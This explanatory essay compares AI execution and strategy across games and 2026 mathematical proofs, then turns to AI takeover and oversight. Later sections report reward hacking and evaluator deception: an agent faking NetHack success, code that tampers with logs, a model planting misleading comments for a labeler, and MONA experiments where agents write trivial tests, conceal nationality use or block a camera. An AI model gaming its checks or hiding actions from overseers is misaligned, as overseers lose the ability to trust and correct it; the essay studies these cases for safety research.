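These versions had less training than the full program, played only one race on one map, and competed only with other programs. But TLO noticed the same pattern in the main project. He told Rock Paper Shotgun, in *I spoke to Google about their AI*, that before DeepMind limited its speed, AlphaStar often favored a single type of unit and won with one perfectly executed attack. Its strategies became more varied very soon after the change.

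Another result suggests why. When Vinyals and colleagues applied the same limit to a version that had only learned to imitate people, its performance did not change. An agent that copies human play has little use for extra actions, but one that learns by winning will find uses for them and may then have less need for good plans.

This supports p.b.'s side. If an AI can win easily by carrying out a simple plan extremely well, its training may never push it to discover a brilliant one. The FootsiesGym agents that learned only to wait and react are another example. But the same evidence suggests that slowing an AI down may not make it more predictable, since the slower AlphaStar used a greater variety of plans.

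Even the slower AlphaStar depended heavily on human ideas. It began by imitating 971,000 recorded games, and later training penalized it for straying too far from human habits. Vinyals and colleagues considered this essential, because an agent that experiments at random is very unlikely to discover a plan that needs thousands of correct steps. For instance, an agent that is good with ground units will do worse when it first tries aircraft, and will probably give them up before it learns to use them.

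Professionals nevertheless found AlphaStar's style unusual. Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer said it had the speed of the best professionals but strategies entirely its own. Before the stricter limits, TLO had said that it used well-known strategies in unexpected ways and played some he had never considered. In training, for example, AlphaStar learned to strengthen its economy by putting more workers on a base than seemed necessary. Adding workers requires no special speed, so it is better evidence of new ideas than the Stalker armies are.

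APM is also an imperfect measure of execution. MaNa's burst of 615 APM shows that his fingers could move faster than they did in battle, where he was probably limited by how quickly he could decide which unit to move and where. Limiting AlphaStar's actions does not slow its decisions like this, because it can still take its whole army into account before choosing each action. So a program that obeys a human limit on clicking may still make decisions much faster than a person.

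### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 adds teamwork. Two teams of five players try to destroy the main building in each other's base, and each player controls one "hero". OpenAI's program for the game, OpenAI Five, controlled each of its five heroes with a separate copy of the same neural network.

In June 2018, OpenAI's Dota 2 program reacted in 82.5 ms on average, according to a calculation from OpenAI's Greg Brockman in The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018). Later that summer, OpenAI raised the reaction time from 80 to 200 ms and saw no evidence that the program played differently. It attributed the program's strength to teamwork and coordination more than reflexes. But OpenAI gave no match results for the two reaction times, so this was closer to an observation than a measured handicap test.

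The copies hardly communicated. They could coordinate because they shared a network, saw nearly the same information and had learned to value the same results. A setting called "team spirit" controlled how much each hero cared about its teammates' rewards. If ρ is a hero's own reward and ρ̄ is the team's average, the hero learned to maximize

(1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄

where τ is the team spirit, from 0 for a selfish hero to 1 for one that cares only about the team. Human teammates can also share a goal, but they can't be copies of one another. This is a small version of the advantage Karnofsky expects from many copies of an AI, and a longer reaction time does nothing to remove it.

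The program lost to professionals at a tournament in August 2018 but beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 in April 2019. OpenAI (2019) described this as the first time an AI had beaten the world champions in an esport. Irpan (2019), an outside researcher, found the program's reaction times more believable than before. He noted that one ranking put OG only about 11th in the world at the time, but he still expected the program to beat the higher-ranked teams with enough training.

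OpenAI then let the public play against the program for four days. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. People abandoned 3,140 of those games, which counted as wins for the program, but it also won 99.0% of the rest. Twenty-nine of the 3,193 teams beat it at least once.

The program had advantages besides coordination. It received all the visible information at every step, while a person has to click around the map to find it. The match also used only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, which made much of the professionals' knowledge useless. However, people wrote the rules the program used to buy most of its equipment, so some of its strategy came from them.

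Some of its habits were unusual but easy to copy. It gave early gold to supporting heroes, whom human teams usually leave poor, and it often spent gold to revive dead heroes early in the game, when professionals preferred to save it. OG also revived heroes early and often when it won the world championship again in August 2019, and many followers of the game saw the program's influence. As with Diplodocus's naval Germany in Diplomacy, human players could adopt this plan without getting any faster.

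### Racing lines

In racing, the plan is mostly the line a driver takes through the corners, and a more precise driver can choose a line with less room for error. Sony's program Gran Turismo Sophy beat a team of top players of the driving game Gran Turismo in October 2021. It reacted in about 23 to 30 ms, compared with 200 to 250 ms for a professional athlete. Its developers reported in *Nature* in 2022 that versions retrained with delays of 100, 200 and 250 ms each still drove a superhuman lap.

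The delay tests were time trials, with no other car on the track. A driver who knows what comes next can prepare for it, so slow reactions should matter less there than in a race or a fight. The result does show that Sophy's fast laps didn't depend on fast reactions, but they may have depended on extremely accurate steering and braking.

Human drivers could also take some of Sophy's lines. Emily Jones, who raced against it, said she braked later than Sophy into the first corner, but Sophy came out faster and beat her to the next one. She hadn't noticed the option of braking earlier until she saw Sophy do it, and decided she should do the same.

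In 2023, a drone called Swift from the University of Zurich won 15 of 25 real-world races against three champion pilots. It reacted in about 40 ms, compared with about 220 ms for the pilots, although its camera took only a quarter as many pictures per second as theirs. In the hardest maneuver, the pilots were faster at the beginning and end but slower overall. Swift's developers suggested that it planned further ahead while the pilots thought only about the next gate, which would mean that some of its apparent advantage in control came from better planning.

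Swift's execution was far from flawless. It lost ten races, eight because it hit a gate or its opponent and two because it was slower. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat human champions in a knockout race in Abu Dhabi using a single camera. Neither contest showed how an AI would do at human speed, since both drones kept their faster reactions.

### Comparing the tests

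No test removed every physical advantage at once.

| Test | What the researchers limited | What remained of the advantage | What they left unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quake III, 2018 | accuracy | the agents still won more often than humans | reaction time |
| Melee, 2018 | reaction time | close losses to a top player | precision of button presses; direct access to game data |
| StarCraft II, January 2019 | view of the map | lost its one game against MaNa | bursts of speed; precision |
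| StarCraft II, October 2019 | view, delays and number of actions | rated above 99.8% of players, but not superhuman | precision; speed of decisions |
| Dota 2, 2018–2019 | reaction time | beat the world champions | coordination; access to all visible information at once |
| Gran Turismo, 2022 | reaction time | superhuman laps on an empty track | precision of steering and braking |

The programs kept the most of their advantage where the researchers left them another physical advantage, or where they could predict what was coming. Their advantage shrank most in Melee, where almost everything depends on reacting to an opponent. But the games differ too much for the table to be read as a single experiment. The agents in Melee and StarCraft also trained under their new limits, so their results reflect any new plans they learned to suit those limits, whereas the Quake III agents had to use their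 old plans with worse aim.

Research on real-time games also lacks a test of human plans with machine execution. Researchers could have had AlphaStar follow a professional's plan for a whole game with no limit on its speed, then compared the results with those of its own plan under the same conditions. AlphaStar could already follow the order in which a human had built an army, because its training sometimes rewarded it for doing so. Vinyals and colleagues used this to keep its strategies varied, not to test how well human plans would do against professionals.

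A test with stricter limits on the AI may still happen. On November 25, 2025, Elon Musk proposed a 2026 match between Grok 5, a model from his company xAI, and the best human team at League of Legends, a five-against-five game similar to Dota 2. According to VnExpress' *Elon Musk challenges top League of Legends team to face AI Grok*, Grok would see the game only through a camera pointed at a monitor and react and click no faster than a person. Sheep Esports reported that T1, the 2025 world champions, accepted, and that a co-founder of Riot Games, the game's publisher, was interested in discussing the match.

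The match does not seem to have taken place. *Forget GTA 6 (ahem)* (Allan, 2026) reported that xAI's new model in late September 2026 was still Grok 4.7, which suggests that the model Musk intended to use was not ready. Even under his rules, Grok could click more accurately than a person, and if one model controlled all five characters, it could coordinate them better than any human team could.

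## Do the results hold outside games

If Grok ever plays League of Legends under Musk's rules, both sides will know exactly what counts as winning, and the AI can practice on a perfect copy of the game. An AI trying to take over a market or a country would have neither advantage. Outside games, most plans can be tried only a few times, chance events interfere, and nobody knows all the rules or can list everything a player might do. Some of these differences make long, precise plans less reliable, while others leave more room for unusual ones.

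### Noise, trials and open rules

Noise means events that no player controls, such as a storm, a resignation or a bank failure. It limits what careful execution can achieve. By the p^n formula, an AI with 99.9% accuracy per step completes a 100-step plan about 90% of the time, and a person with 99% accuracy 37% of the time. If outside events also ruin 1% of the steps, those figures fall to 33% and 13%. The AI is still about two and a half times as likely to succeed as the person, but even perfect execution would raise its chance only to 37%. It would do better with a shorter plan, or with one it could change when something goes wrong.

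Having few trials hurts unusual plans most. To be reasonably sure that a plan wins 55% of the time and not 50%, a player has to try it about 800 times. A program that learns by self-play can easily do that, but no one could test a plan for a coup that many times. Familiar plans have a history that shows roughly how often they work. For a new plan, an AI would have to rely on its own model of the world, which might be wrong.

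Open rules have the opposite effect. A chess position usually offers a few dozen legal moves, which anyone can list, but a company in a legal dispute can settle, buy its opponent, lobby for a new law or do something no company has ever done. Such a domain is rich in Yudkowsky's sense, so it probably contains good plans that people have missed.

An AI would have more unusual plans to choose from outside games, but they are harder to test. It could partly avoid this problem by working in fields where tests are easy to run, such as software and mathematics, or by dividing an unusual plan into parts it can test separately.

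### The engineer and the chief executive

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman expected these conditions to determine where AI would be strongest. GPT-3 was a leading language model when they wrote, but they already accepted that AI would overtake people in software engineering, hacking and at least parts of science. They doubted it would gain a similar advantage in long-term strategy.

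Their distinction between short-term and long-term goals depends on when someone can judge the work. Engineers can test a bridge design before anyone builds it, so designing a bridge counts as a short-term goal even if it takes months. But nobody can confidently judge a company's ten-year plan until the company has carried it out.

Barak and Edelman compare long-term strategy to weather forecasting. Complex models predict the next few days far better than simple rules do, but their advantage shrinks for forecasts further ahead, until a simple rule does just as well. If companies and countries are similarly unpredictable, an AI gains little from "three-dimensional chess", Barak and Edelman's term for working out a huge tree of moves and countermoves years in advance.

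Long tasks are also hard to learn by trial and error, for the same reason that long plans tend to fail. If each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, a system that is rewarded only after 100 steps gets that far in about 0.6% of its attempts and learns almost nothing from the rest. AlphaZero could cope because chess allows few moves and a program can return to an earlier position and try something else.

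Barak and Edelman add some evidence about human leaders. On the Swedish army's entrance tests, men who went on to run companies with at least 250 employees scored 0.85 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.2 for doctors. The chief executives earned three times as much as the doctors. If leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%.

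Barak and Edelman also point out that, unlike a chess player, people in a conflict with an AI would have AI tools of their own. They imagine a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing against a company run entirely by AI, and they expect the AI-run company to have little advantage, if any.

This is close to p.b.'s view of what AI does best, since an AI engineer carries out well-defined work extremely well. But Barak and Edelman reach a different conclusion about who would win, because people can use the same superhuman execution to carry out their own plans.

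One reader replied that an AI needs only one "three-dimensional chess" strategy to work, whereas Barak and Edelman would have to rule out all such strategies. Another objected to their treating science as short-term work. The mathematician Richard Hamilton, for example, outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, when it was far from obvious that the approach would succeed. Grigori Perelman later turned it into a proof.

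### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, agreed with much of the essay. He thought that AI would probably have its greatest advantage in short, well-defined tasks, and he was skeptical that an AI would outwit humanity through elaborate strategy. He considered the Swedish comparison the weakest part because test scores measure only some of the abilities a leader needs, experience matters a great deal, and companies don't choose their leaders perfectly. If anything, he thought, the high pay of chief executives suggests that their ability has a large effect.

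His main disagreement was about whether an AI needs to be a superior strategist to be dangerous. He imagined a company training an AI to write software. The company could judge the code by reading it and asking the AI to explain its decisions, or by running it and seeing what users say in the first hour. Running the code gives better feedback, so competition pushes companies toward it. But judging code this way rewards any code that appears to work, including code that alters the logs or hides complaints.

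Suppose the company discovers the tampering weeks later and trains the AI not to do it again. The AI may learn not to tamper, or it may learn to avoid only the tampering that the company will eventually notice. In the second case, its goals would extend weeks or months ahead, even though the company only wanted it to do short tasks. If the company keeps correcting every failure it can detect, the failures that remain will be those it can't detect or can't undo. Christiano's "wild guess" was a 40% chance that tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the same methods.

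He also doubted that people could rely on short-term AIs for protection. If many AI systems had the same faults, those guarding humanity might join the others.

A reader objected that tampering would hurt the company using the AI, so the company would have a strong reason to find and fix it. Christiano agreed that companies would fix whatever affected their profits. But he worried that the quickest fix would be more training against the cases they had caught, which could teach the AI to hide the rest.

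Developers now use reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error for a reward, to teach language models mathematics and programming, as Dharna and colleagues describe. Barak and Edelman's earlier observation that it had achieved very little outside games therefore no longer holds, and the feedback Christiano worried about is now routinely used.

Models have also fooled their evaluators, as he expected. In one system, a language model wrote programming puzzles and another labeled the skills each puzzle required. The first began adding comments that listed skills the code didn't use, and the second copied those skills into its labels. The researchers noticed and hid the comments from the labeler. This case supports both Christiano and the reader who objected, because the cheating required no long-term strategy and people could stop it. It is much harder to observe whether many such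 corrections eventually produce an AI with long-term goals, because an AI that tampers only when nobody will find out leaves the same records as an honest one.

Christiano's scenario doesn't require unusual strategies. An AI with ordinary long-term judgment could succeed because of its short-term skills and how much work people had handed over to it. This scenario is closer to p.b.'s view than to King's.

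### How the Riemann hypothesis fell

Mathematics lets us look at some of these differences separately. As in chess, the rules are exact, a failed attempt wastes only time, and no outside event can ruin a proof halfway. But a mathematician can introduce any definition or borrow from any field, so nobody can list the possible moves. If AI finds new ideas when its options are open and its work can be checked, it should find them in mathematics.

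The most famous test is the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis implies that the prime numbers never stray too far from their expected distribution (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Written out for people to read, it would fill more than 250,000 pages.

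Most of that length was unnecessary, although it suggests known methods pursued far beyond human patience. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that within five days, a group at Anthropic working with Claude rewrote the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length.

Alpöge's own account, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes at length, describes a mixture of old and new. The proof descends from an argument by Sergei Stepanov, who worked in a simpler setting where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. To limit the number N of solutions to an equation, Stepanov's method constructs a function that is zero at every solution, and zero m times over at each. A function of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repetitions, so

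N ≤ D / m

The more repeated zeros the function has, the tighter the limit. The usual way to detect a repeated zero is to differentiate the function, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. This was one obstacle to using the method for the ordinary primes.

Alpöge had been combining two quite different ideas in a toy version of the problem, and he guided Claude to a similar situation in the real one. They considered chaining *theta lifts*, known operations that transfer functions between different systems of symmetries, so that each lift would serve as one repetition. For a sum over prime powers up to X, Claude proposed a chain of √X lifts, or 1,000 for a sum up to a million. Alpöge wrote that this one line would make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and then asked what else the length could have been.

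The suggestion was new to experts, but it seemed natural to one of them as soon as he saw it. It did not look dumb, as King would expect, and it was hardly "less than brilliant". The best comparison from the games is AlphaZero's chess puzzles, where the grandmasters already knew every idea but not when to use it.

### Last stretch or new idea?

Other mathematicians put more emphasis on the proof's use of existing mathematics. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio saw most of the last 50 years of number theory in the argument. Terence Tao, on a first look, found that it drew on large parts of two major research programs.

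龙 (2026) interviewed three mathematicians about the proof for *数学进入了一个新纪元* ("Mathematics has entered a new era"). James Maynard of Oxford compared it to a race in which people had covered the long, difficult distance and AI had run the last short stretch. Xu Wenqiang of Tsinghua University thought that AI could combine existing knowledge to solve hard problems, but could not yet produce a revolutionary idea like Riemann's use of complex analysis to study primes.

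Few human proofs would pass Xu's test either. Perelman also finished work that Hamilton had started, and nobody concludes that he had no new ideas. Maynard and Xu show that Claude did not invent a new branch of mathematics. An AI in a conflict would not need to do anything comparable, since a new combination of known methods could be enough to surprise its opponents.

The proof also required execution that few people could match. Alpöge said he had not yet mastered all the mathematics in it when he released it. Nobody knows whether anyone else had considered the same route, but a person who did might have dropped it because it drew on too many fields. If so, it is another plan that is good only for a player able to carry it out.

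A human attempt that appeared the same day shows how hard it is to keep a long argument free of errors. Alessandro Masullo had reportedly worked for 12 years, without AI, on a 940-page draft proof of the generalized hypothesis. Within about eight hours of a colleague posting it, readers using several AI models had reported problems. Claude's proof was vastly longer, but Lean had checked every step. Lean guarded against errors roughly as voting did in the million-step Towers of Hanoi, except that its results don't depend on which answer is most common.

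The proof works, but for now it is largely opaque. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". This may change. Maynard expects a complete readable version within a few years, and Rubinstein has already written a 265-page guide with the help of several AI models, although it leaves 13 of the statements it relies on unproved. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that people had also managed to understand an earlier AI proof of a weaker statement. These proofs look more like Yudkowsky's air conditioner, which a person can understand after learning the missing facts, than like the 262-move chess ending.

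Yates thinks the proof of the Riemann hypothesis may be mathematics' Move 37. In one respect it is more informative, because people had named the problem in advance as a warning sign, while they remember Move 37 as the most surprising of a program's many moves. Yudkowsky, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, said earlier results left open whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. A week before the announcement, forecasters on the site Metaculus still expected a proof around 2035.

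The selection problem does apply to much of the other work. In October, OpenAI released 377 mathematical results, most of them from a single prompt, whereas Alpöge had guided Claude for months. A system that tries known methods on thousands of problems will solve those where the methods work. Without knowing which problems it failed to solve, we can't judge how inventive the system was from the number of successes.

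### Three other proofs

Some of that autumn's results are hard to explain as known methods applied widely. The school method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices (square tables of numbers) takes about n³ steps. Decades of work had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to reach 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes how OpenAI's AI proved that the true value is 2.25. For matrices with a million rows, lowering the exponent from 2.37 to 2.25 cuts the number of steps roughly fivefold, if nothing else changes.

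The AI found a faster method that specialists had missed, and it proved that no method can be faster still. Those who hoped for an exponent of 2 could not have reached it through better execution, because it is impossible. Outside researchers have since re-proved the faster method, so people could follow the AI's plan once they had seen it.

Another OpenAI result disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns polyhedra, the many-dimensional relatives of cubes and pyramids. According to the conjecture, you can always get from one corner to any other along fairly few edges, at most some fixed power of the number of faces. Kalai (2026) discusses the disproof in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*.

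Disproving this conjecture requires an infinite family of polyhedra whose longest routes grow faster than any fixed power. A fast computer can't refute it by checking polyhedra one at a time, because a high enough power will always allow for the longest route on any single polyhedron. Computers can search for promising small cases, but a person or machine still has to find a construction that works for all sizes.

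The most direct testimony about where the ideas came from concerns the minimum spanning tree problem, which is to find the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects every point in a network. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method that uses no randomness and whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the network. Researchers had sought such a method for decades. As Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically GPT-6.2 Astra. Their own part was to check, simplify and clarify the work.

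The AI supplied the plan and people did some of the careful work afterwards, which is the reverse of what p.b. would expect. But the authors could evidently understand and even simplify the AI's ideas, so this doesn't show that the ideas were strange.

Barak and Edelman's division holds up better than these results might suggest. They would count a proof as short-term work, however long it takes, because others can check it when it is finished. People also chose the problems. Shing-Tung Yau, another mathematician 龙 interviewed, thinks AI cannot ask the important questions. But it was a mistake to expect checkable work to be mostly execution, because AI can have new ideas within a task that people have set.

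### Ordinary research and old ciphers

The same Astra model did much worse at everyday research. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (2026) gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

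On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. They had trouble picking out the key findings, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. If these results were our only evidence about AI in 2026, they would be a strong reason not to expect unusual strategies.

These results probably differ from the proofs partly because proofs are easier to check. A bad idea for a proof fails visibly, so a system can discard many of them and keep the one that works. A research report has no such test, and a model that rates its own writing above better work will not identify its first idea as dull. The proofs are also the best results from many attempts, often on problems chosen by experts, while Epoch's scores are averages over a fixed set of tasks.

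Yudkowsky makes a similar distinction in his comment on the Riemann proof. He thinks the methods behind the proof could make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". But he counts making better AI as testable, so he finds this limit much less reassuring than Barak and Edelman do. An AI might use testable work to improve its judgment about everything else.

Historical ciphers are a purer case of execution. AFP (2026) reported in *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* that people using general-purpose AI models solved dozens of them in the autumn of 2026. The engineer Carter Church used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September.

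Codebreakers usually guess what kind of cipher they have, try likely words and see whether the rest turns into readable text. This takes patience and wide knowledge of old languages and spelling more than a new strategy. Few people had time to do this for every obscure letter in an archive, but the AI did. A correct solution is also easy to recognize. p.b.'s account fits these cases very well, although breaking a cipher is a much simpler goal than defeating an opponent who changes the cipher in response.

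### Loopholes

Researchers have collected many cases in which an AI exploited a gap in its task in a way nobody expected. People often cite these cases first as evidence for unusual strategies. Three cases that Dharna and colleagues describe show what this evidence can and can't support.

In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell let an evolutionary algorithm connect electronic components on a real circuit board. It made random changes and kept the circuits that scored best. They wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady rhythm, at 25,000 cycles per second. To make the task harder, they left out capacitors, the parts that normally set the timing. One circuit earned an almost perfect score, but its output fluctuated rapidly. The algorithm had built a radio that used tracks on the board as an antenna and amplified signals from nearby computers. Those signals looked steady enough during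 the two milliseconds in which the test measured them.

The algorithm's oscillator worked by receiving a signal from a nearby computer, a method no engineer would have listed. The case for unusual strategies predicts this kind of result in a setting with open rules, and it happened in the physical world rather than in a simulation. But the algorithm found the trick through random changes and many trials, without any understanding of radio, and people had missed it mostly because they knew what the test was supposed to measure.

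Greater ability did matter in a game called NetHack. The agent's task was to find a character called the Oracle several levels down in a dungeon full of monsters, and its training rewarded it for whatever a language model rated as progress. It was credited with success in 40% of games, far more than the researchers expected, but it was staying on the first level. There it killed and ate a yellow mold, which made it hallucinate, so that every monster kept changing its appearance. Eventually a monster next to it looked like the Oracle, and the program that checked the result counted this as success.

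Earlier algorithms trained on the same task without finding this loophole. The researchers suspect that the language model's guidance led their agent to explore more of the game. So more capable systems may find loopholes that weaker ones miss, even if no single step requires much intelligence.

Both systems passed a test without achieving what the test was meant to measure. The circuit didn't generate a steady rhythm itself, and the agent never met the Oracle. Most tricks like these would be useless as a complete plan for an AI that wanted to control a country, because it would need actual control rather than a high score. They would still be useful against defenses that rely on tests. A password lock checks the password but not who typed it, so an AI that exploits this loophole gains real access.

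In the third case, an AI achieved the real goal through a loophole. Researchers trained it to control the magnetic coils of a tokamak, a machine that holds extremely hot plasma for nuclear fusion. Physicists had spent years refining the existing controllers and doubted that a neural network could replace them. The AI kept the plasma stable for two seconds, partly by using coils meant for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists were impressed but asked the team never to use the coils that way again. The team retrained the AI without control of those coils, and it still succeeded.

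Here the experts had a good reason to reject the plan. They were mainly unwilling to risk the machine, rather than wrong about whether the plan would work. The AI had no information about that risk, and its goal gave it no reason to avoid it. People may reject some plans only because of the damage they would cause. An AI whose goal didn't account for that damage could use those plans without being any smarter than the people who rejected them.

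## What each view implies for supervising AI

The tokamak physicists could see which coils the AI had used, recognize the danger and have the coils removed from its control. Whether people could supervise a superhuman AI in the same way depends partly on where its advantage comes from.

### When people understand the plan

If p.b. is right that the AI's advantage is execution, defenders can list the likely routes to a takeover in advance, starting from what they know about human crime, espionage and coups. A reviewer who reads a proposed plan can usually tell whether it is harmful, so the main difficulty is keeping up with the AI.

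Suppose a plan has ten steps that a reviewer could recognize as harmful, and noticing any one is enough to stop the plan. If the misses are independent, a reviewer who notices half of such steps will miss all ten about once in 1,000 plans, while one who notices 5% will miss all ten about 60% of the time. A long, familiar plan is therefore risky for the AI even if the reviewer is mediocre, but much less risky if the reviewer has stopped paying attention.

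Reviewers who have to approve one request after another often stop looking closely at what they are approving, a problem that *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes as "approval fatigue". To follow an agent properly, they would also have to read its reasoning, plans, choice of tools and messages to other parts of the system.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* acknowledges that people cannot approve every action in a long chain. It recommends that people make decisions at set points, depending on how risky and reversible an action is, along with monitoring, batch review and help from other AI systems. This approach suits the execution view, because people who understand a plan can identify beforehand which points matter.

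Limits set in advance don't always give people a sense of control, though, even in ordinary programming. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports interviews with developers who use AI agents. One kept a "deny list" of things the agent must never delete, but several thought they had little control over what their agents did.

### When people cannot judge the plan

If the advantage is unusual strategy, giving reviewers more time and attention may not help. A reviewer could approve a harmful plan because its purpose isn't apparent, or reject a good one because it looks foolish. For example, one expert called the play of Diplodocus, the Diplomacy program, very weak, although it did well in the tournament.

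*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) points out that someone who understands nothing about an AI's output can still approve or reject it. A one-word approval is fine if the reasoning is on record and the reviewer has read it, but approving an output is dangerous when nobody could find out the reasons for it. If the strong form of Yudkowsky's argument is right, even a complete record might not be enough, because the reviewer could lack the knowledge to interpret it.

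Lists of anticipated threats would also have gaps. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that a kill switch triggered by certain events works only if people can specify those events beforehand, which they often can't do for an agent in a new situation. Undoing the agent's actions requires a safe earlier state to return to, and some actions are irreversible.

Restricting what an AI can control depends less on predicting its plans. Once the tokamak AI had lost control of the coils, it could not carry out any plan that needed them, including plans the physicists had never imagined. But people still have to decide which controls are dangerous, and an AI that controls too little may not be much use.

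### When a plan works only for an AI

If strategy and execution depend on each other, defenders may have already listed a dangerous plan and dismissed it as unworkable. The 1,000-step plan described earlier was nearly hopeless for people but usually worked for a more accurate AI, so a reviewer who knew such a plan well could still badly underestimate its risk.

This mistake is easier to correct than a failure of imagination. Defenders can estimate each plan's chances twice, once for people and once for an AI with a given accuracy, speed and number of copies. They would have to repeat the second estimate whenever AI improved, because a plan can become practical without anyone having a new idea. StarCraft professionals already knew about armies of Stalkers, and could have seen the danger just by asking how such an army would do if its player almost never lost a damaged unit.

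### Rewarding only what an overseer can foresee

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose myopic optimization with non-myopic approval to keep an AI from learning plans that people can't evaluate. It is a response to *reward hacking*, in which an AI earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want if they understood it.

Some reward hacking takes a single step, such as flattering a user to get a good rating. The proposal, MONA for short, targets hacks that take several steps, where an early action makes a later reward easier to get. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages these because it trains the agent to choose each action to maximize

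r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ and r₂ are later ones, and γ is a number up to 1 that can give later rewards less weight. An action gets credit for everything that follows, whether or not anyone understands the connection. This is how a Go program can learn a move that pays off a hundred moves later, and also how an agent can learn to interfere with its own evaluation.

MONA replaces that sum with

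rᴵ + rᴬ

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. Training then works as follows:

1. The agent takes one step, which could be a single action or a longer piece of work.
2. The overseer judges how useful the step is likely to be, without seeing what it eventually leads to.
3. Training makes the step more or less likely according to that judgment and any immediate reward.
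4. The agent continues, but later rewards never change how training treats the earlier step.

David Lindner, who co-wrote the paper, gave an example in an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP (Filan, 2025, *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*). The overseer might let a research agent work for an hour and then judge whether its approach is good, instead of letting it work for a day and grading the result.

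A step that prepares for a hack usually looks odd or pointless, so it should earn less approval than a step that is plainly useful, even if the overseer doesn't detect the hack. The agent may know of a plan that people wouldn't understand, but training gives it no reason to follow that plan.

MONA builds on an earlier proposal by Christiano and bears directly on his worry about companies that judge an AI's code by what happens when they run it. Under this method, they would instead judge the code by what they expect it to do.

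### What the experiments found

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three small tasks. In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then a program to pass them. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but wasn't told to check whether they covered the whole problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. It scored lower on its own tests than the ordinary agent did on its own, but higher on a separate set that neither agent had seen.

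Filan asked why MONA would prevent this, since trivial tests are correct too. Lindner replied that the model checking the tests probably slightly favored thorough ones. The result may therefore depend on the overseer being able to tell, at least roughly, that a trivial test is worse.

In the second task, the agent summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. In the invented data, the applicant's cash flow predicted the right decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. The ordinary agent scored almost perfectly, although a monitor found almost no references to nationality in its summaries. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the agent's score fell sharply, which showed that it was still using nationality. The MONA agent was right about 70% of the time,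 and changing the nationality made no difference.

The third task took up to 50 steps on a four-by-four grid. The agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, after which a camera would end the round. It could earn more by blocking the camera and pushing in a second box. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) confirmed the original contrast using the data Farquhar and colleagues had released, then replaced their ideal overseer with one that had learned from examples.

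| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, ideal overseer | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row provides little evidence about safety, because an agent that fails at nearly everything has few chances to hack. Heath trained that agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and mostly ran each version once. Longer training might have restored the intended behavior or the hacking.

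Farquhar and colleagues also varied how many steps ahead the agent could plan on its own. With an unreliable overseer, an agent that planned only one step ahead often failed at the task, and one that planned too far ahead learned to block the camera. Lindner told Filan that roughly 5 to 15 steps worked well. In a real task, nobody would know in advance where the safe range ended.

Overseers also can't improve their approval simply by checking results. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model make the decision and used its score as the approval. The agent learned to influence that copy through the summary, and the hacking returned.

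### How much performance MONA gives up

An agent trained with MONA can still become better than its overseer. Suppose the approval for each step is the score that a human expert could expect after taking over from there. If training works perfectly, Farquhar and colleagues show that

V_MONA(s) ≥ V_expert(s)

in every situation s, where V is the expected score. The agent chooses the best next step for an expert who would take over afterwards, then does the same again at the following step.

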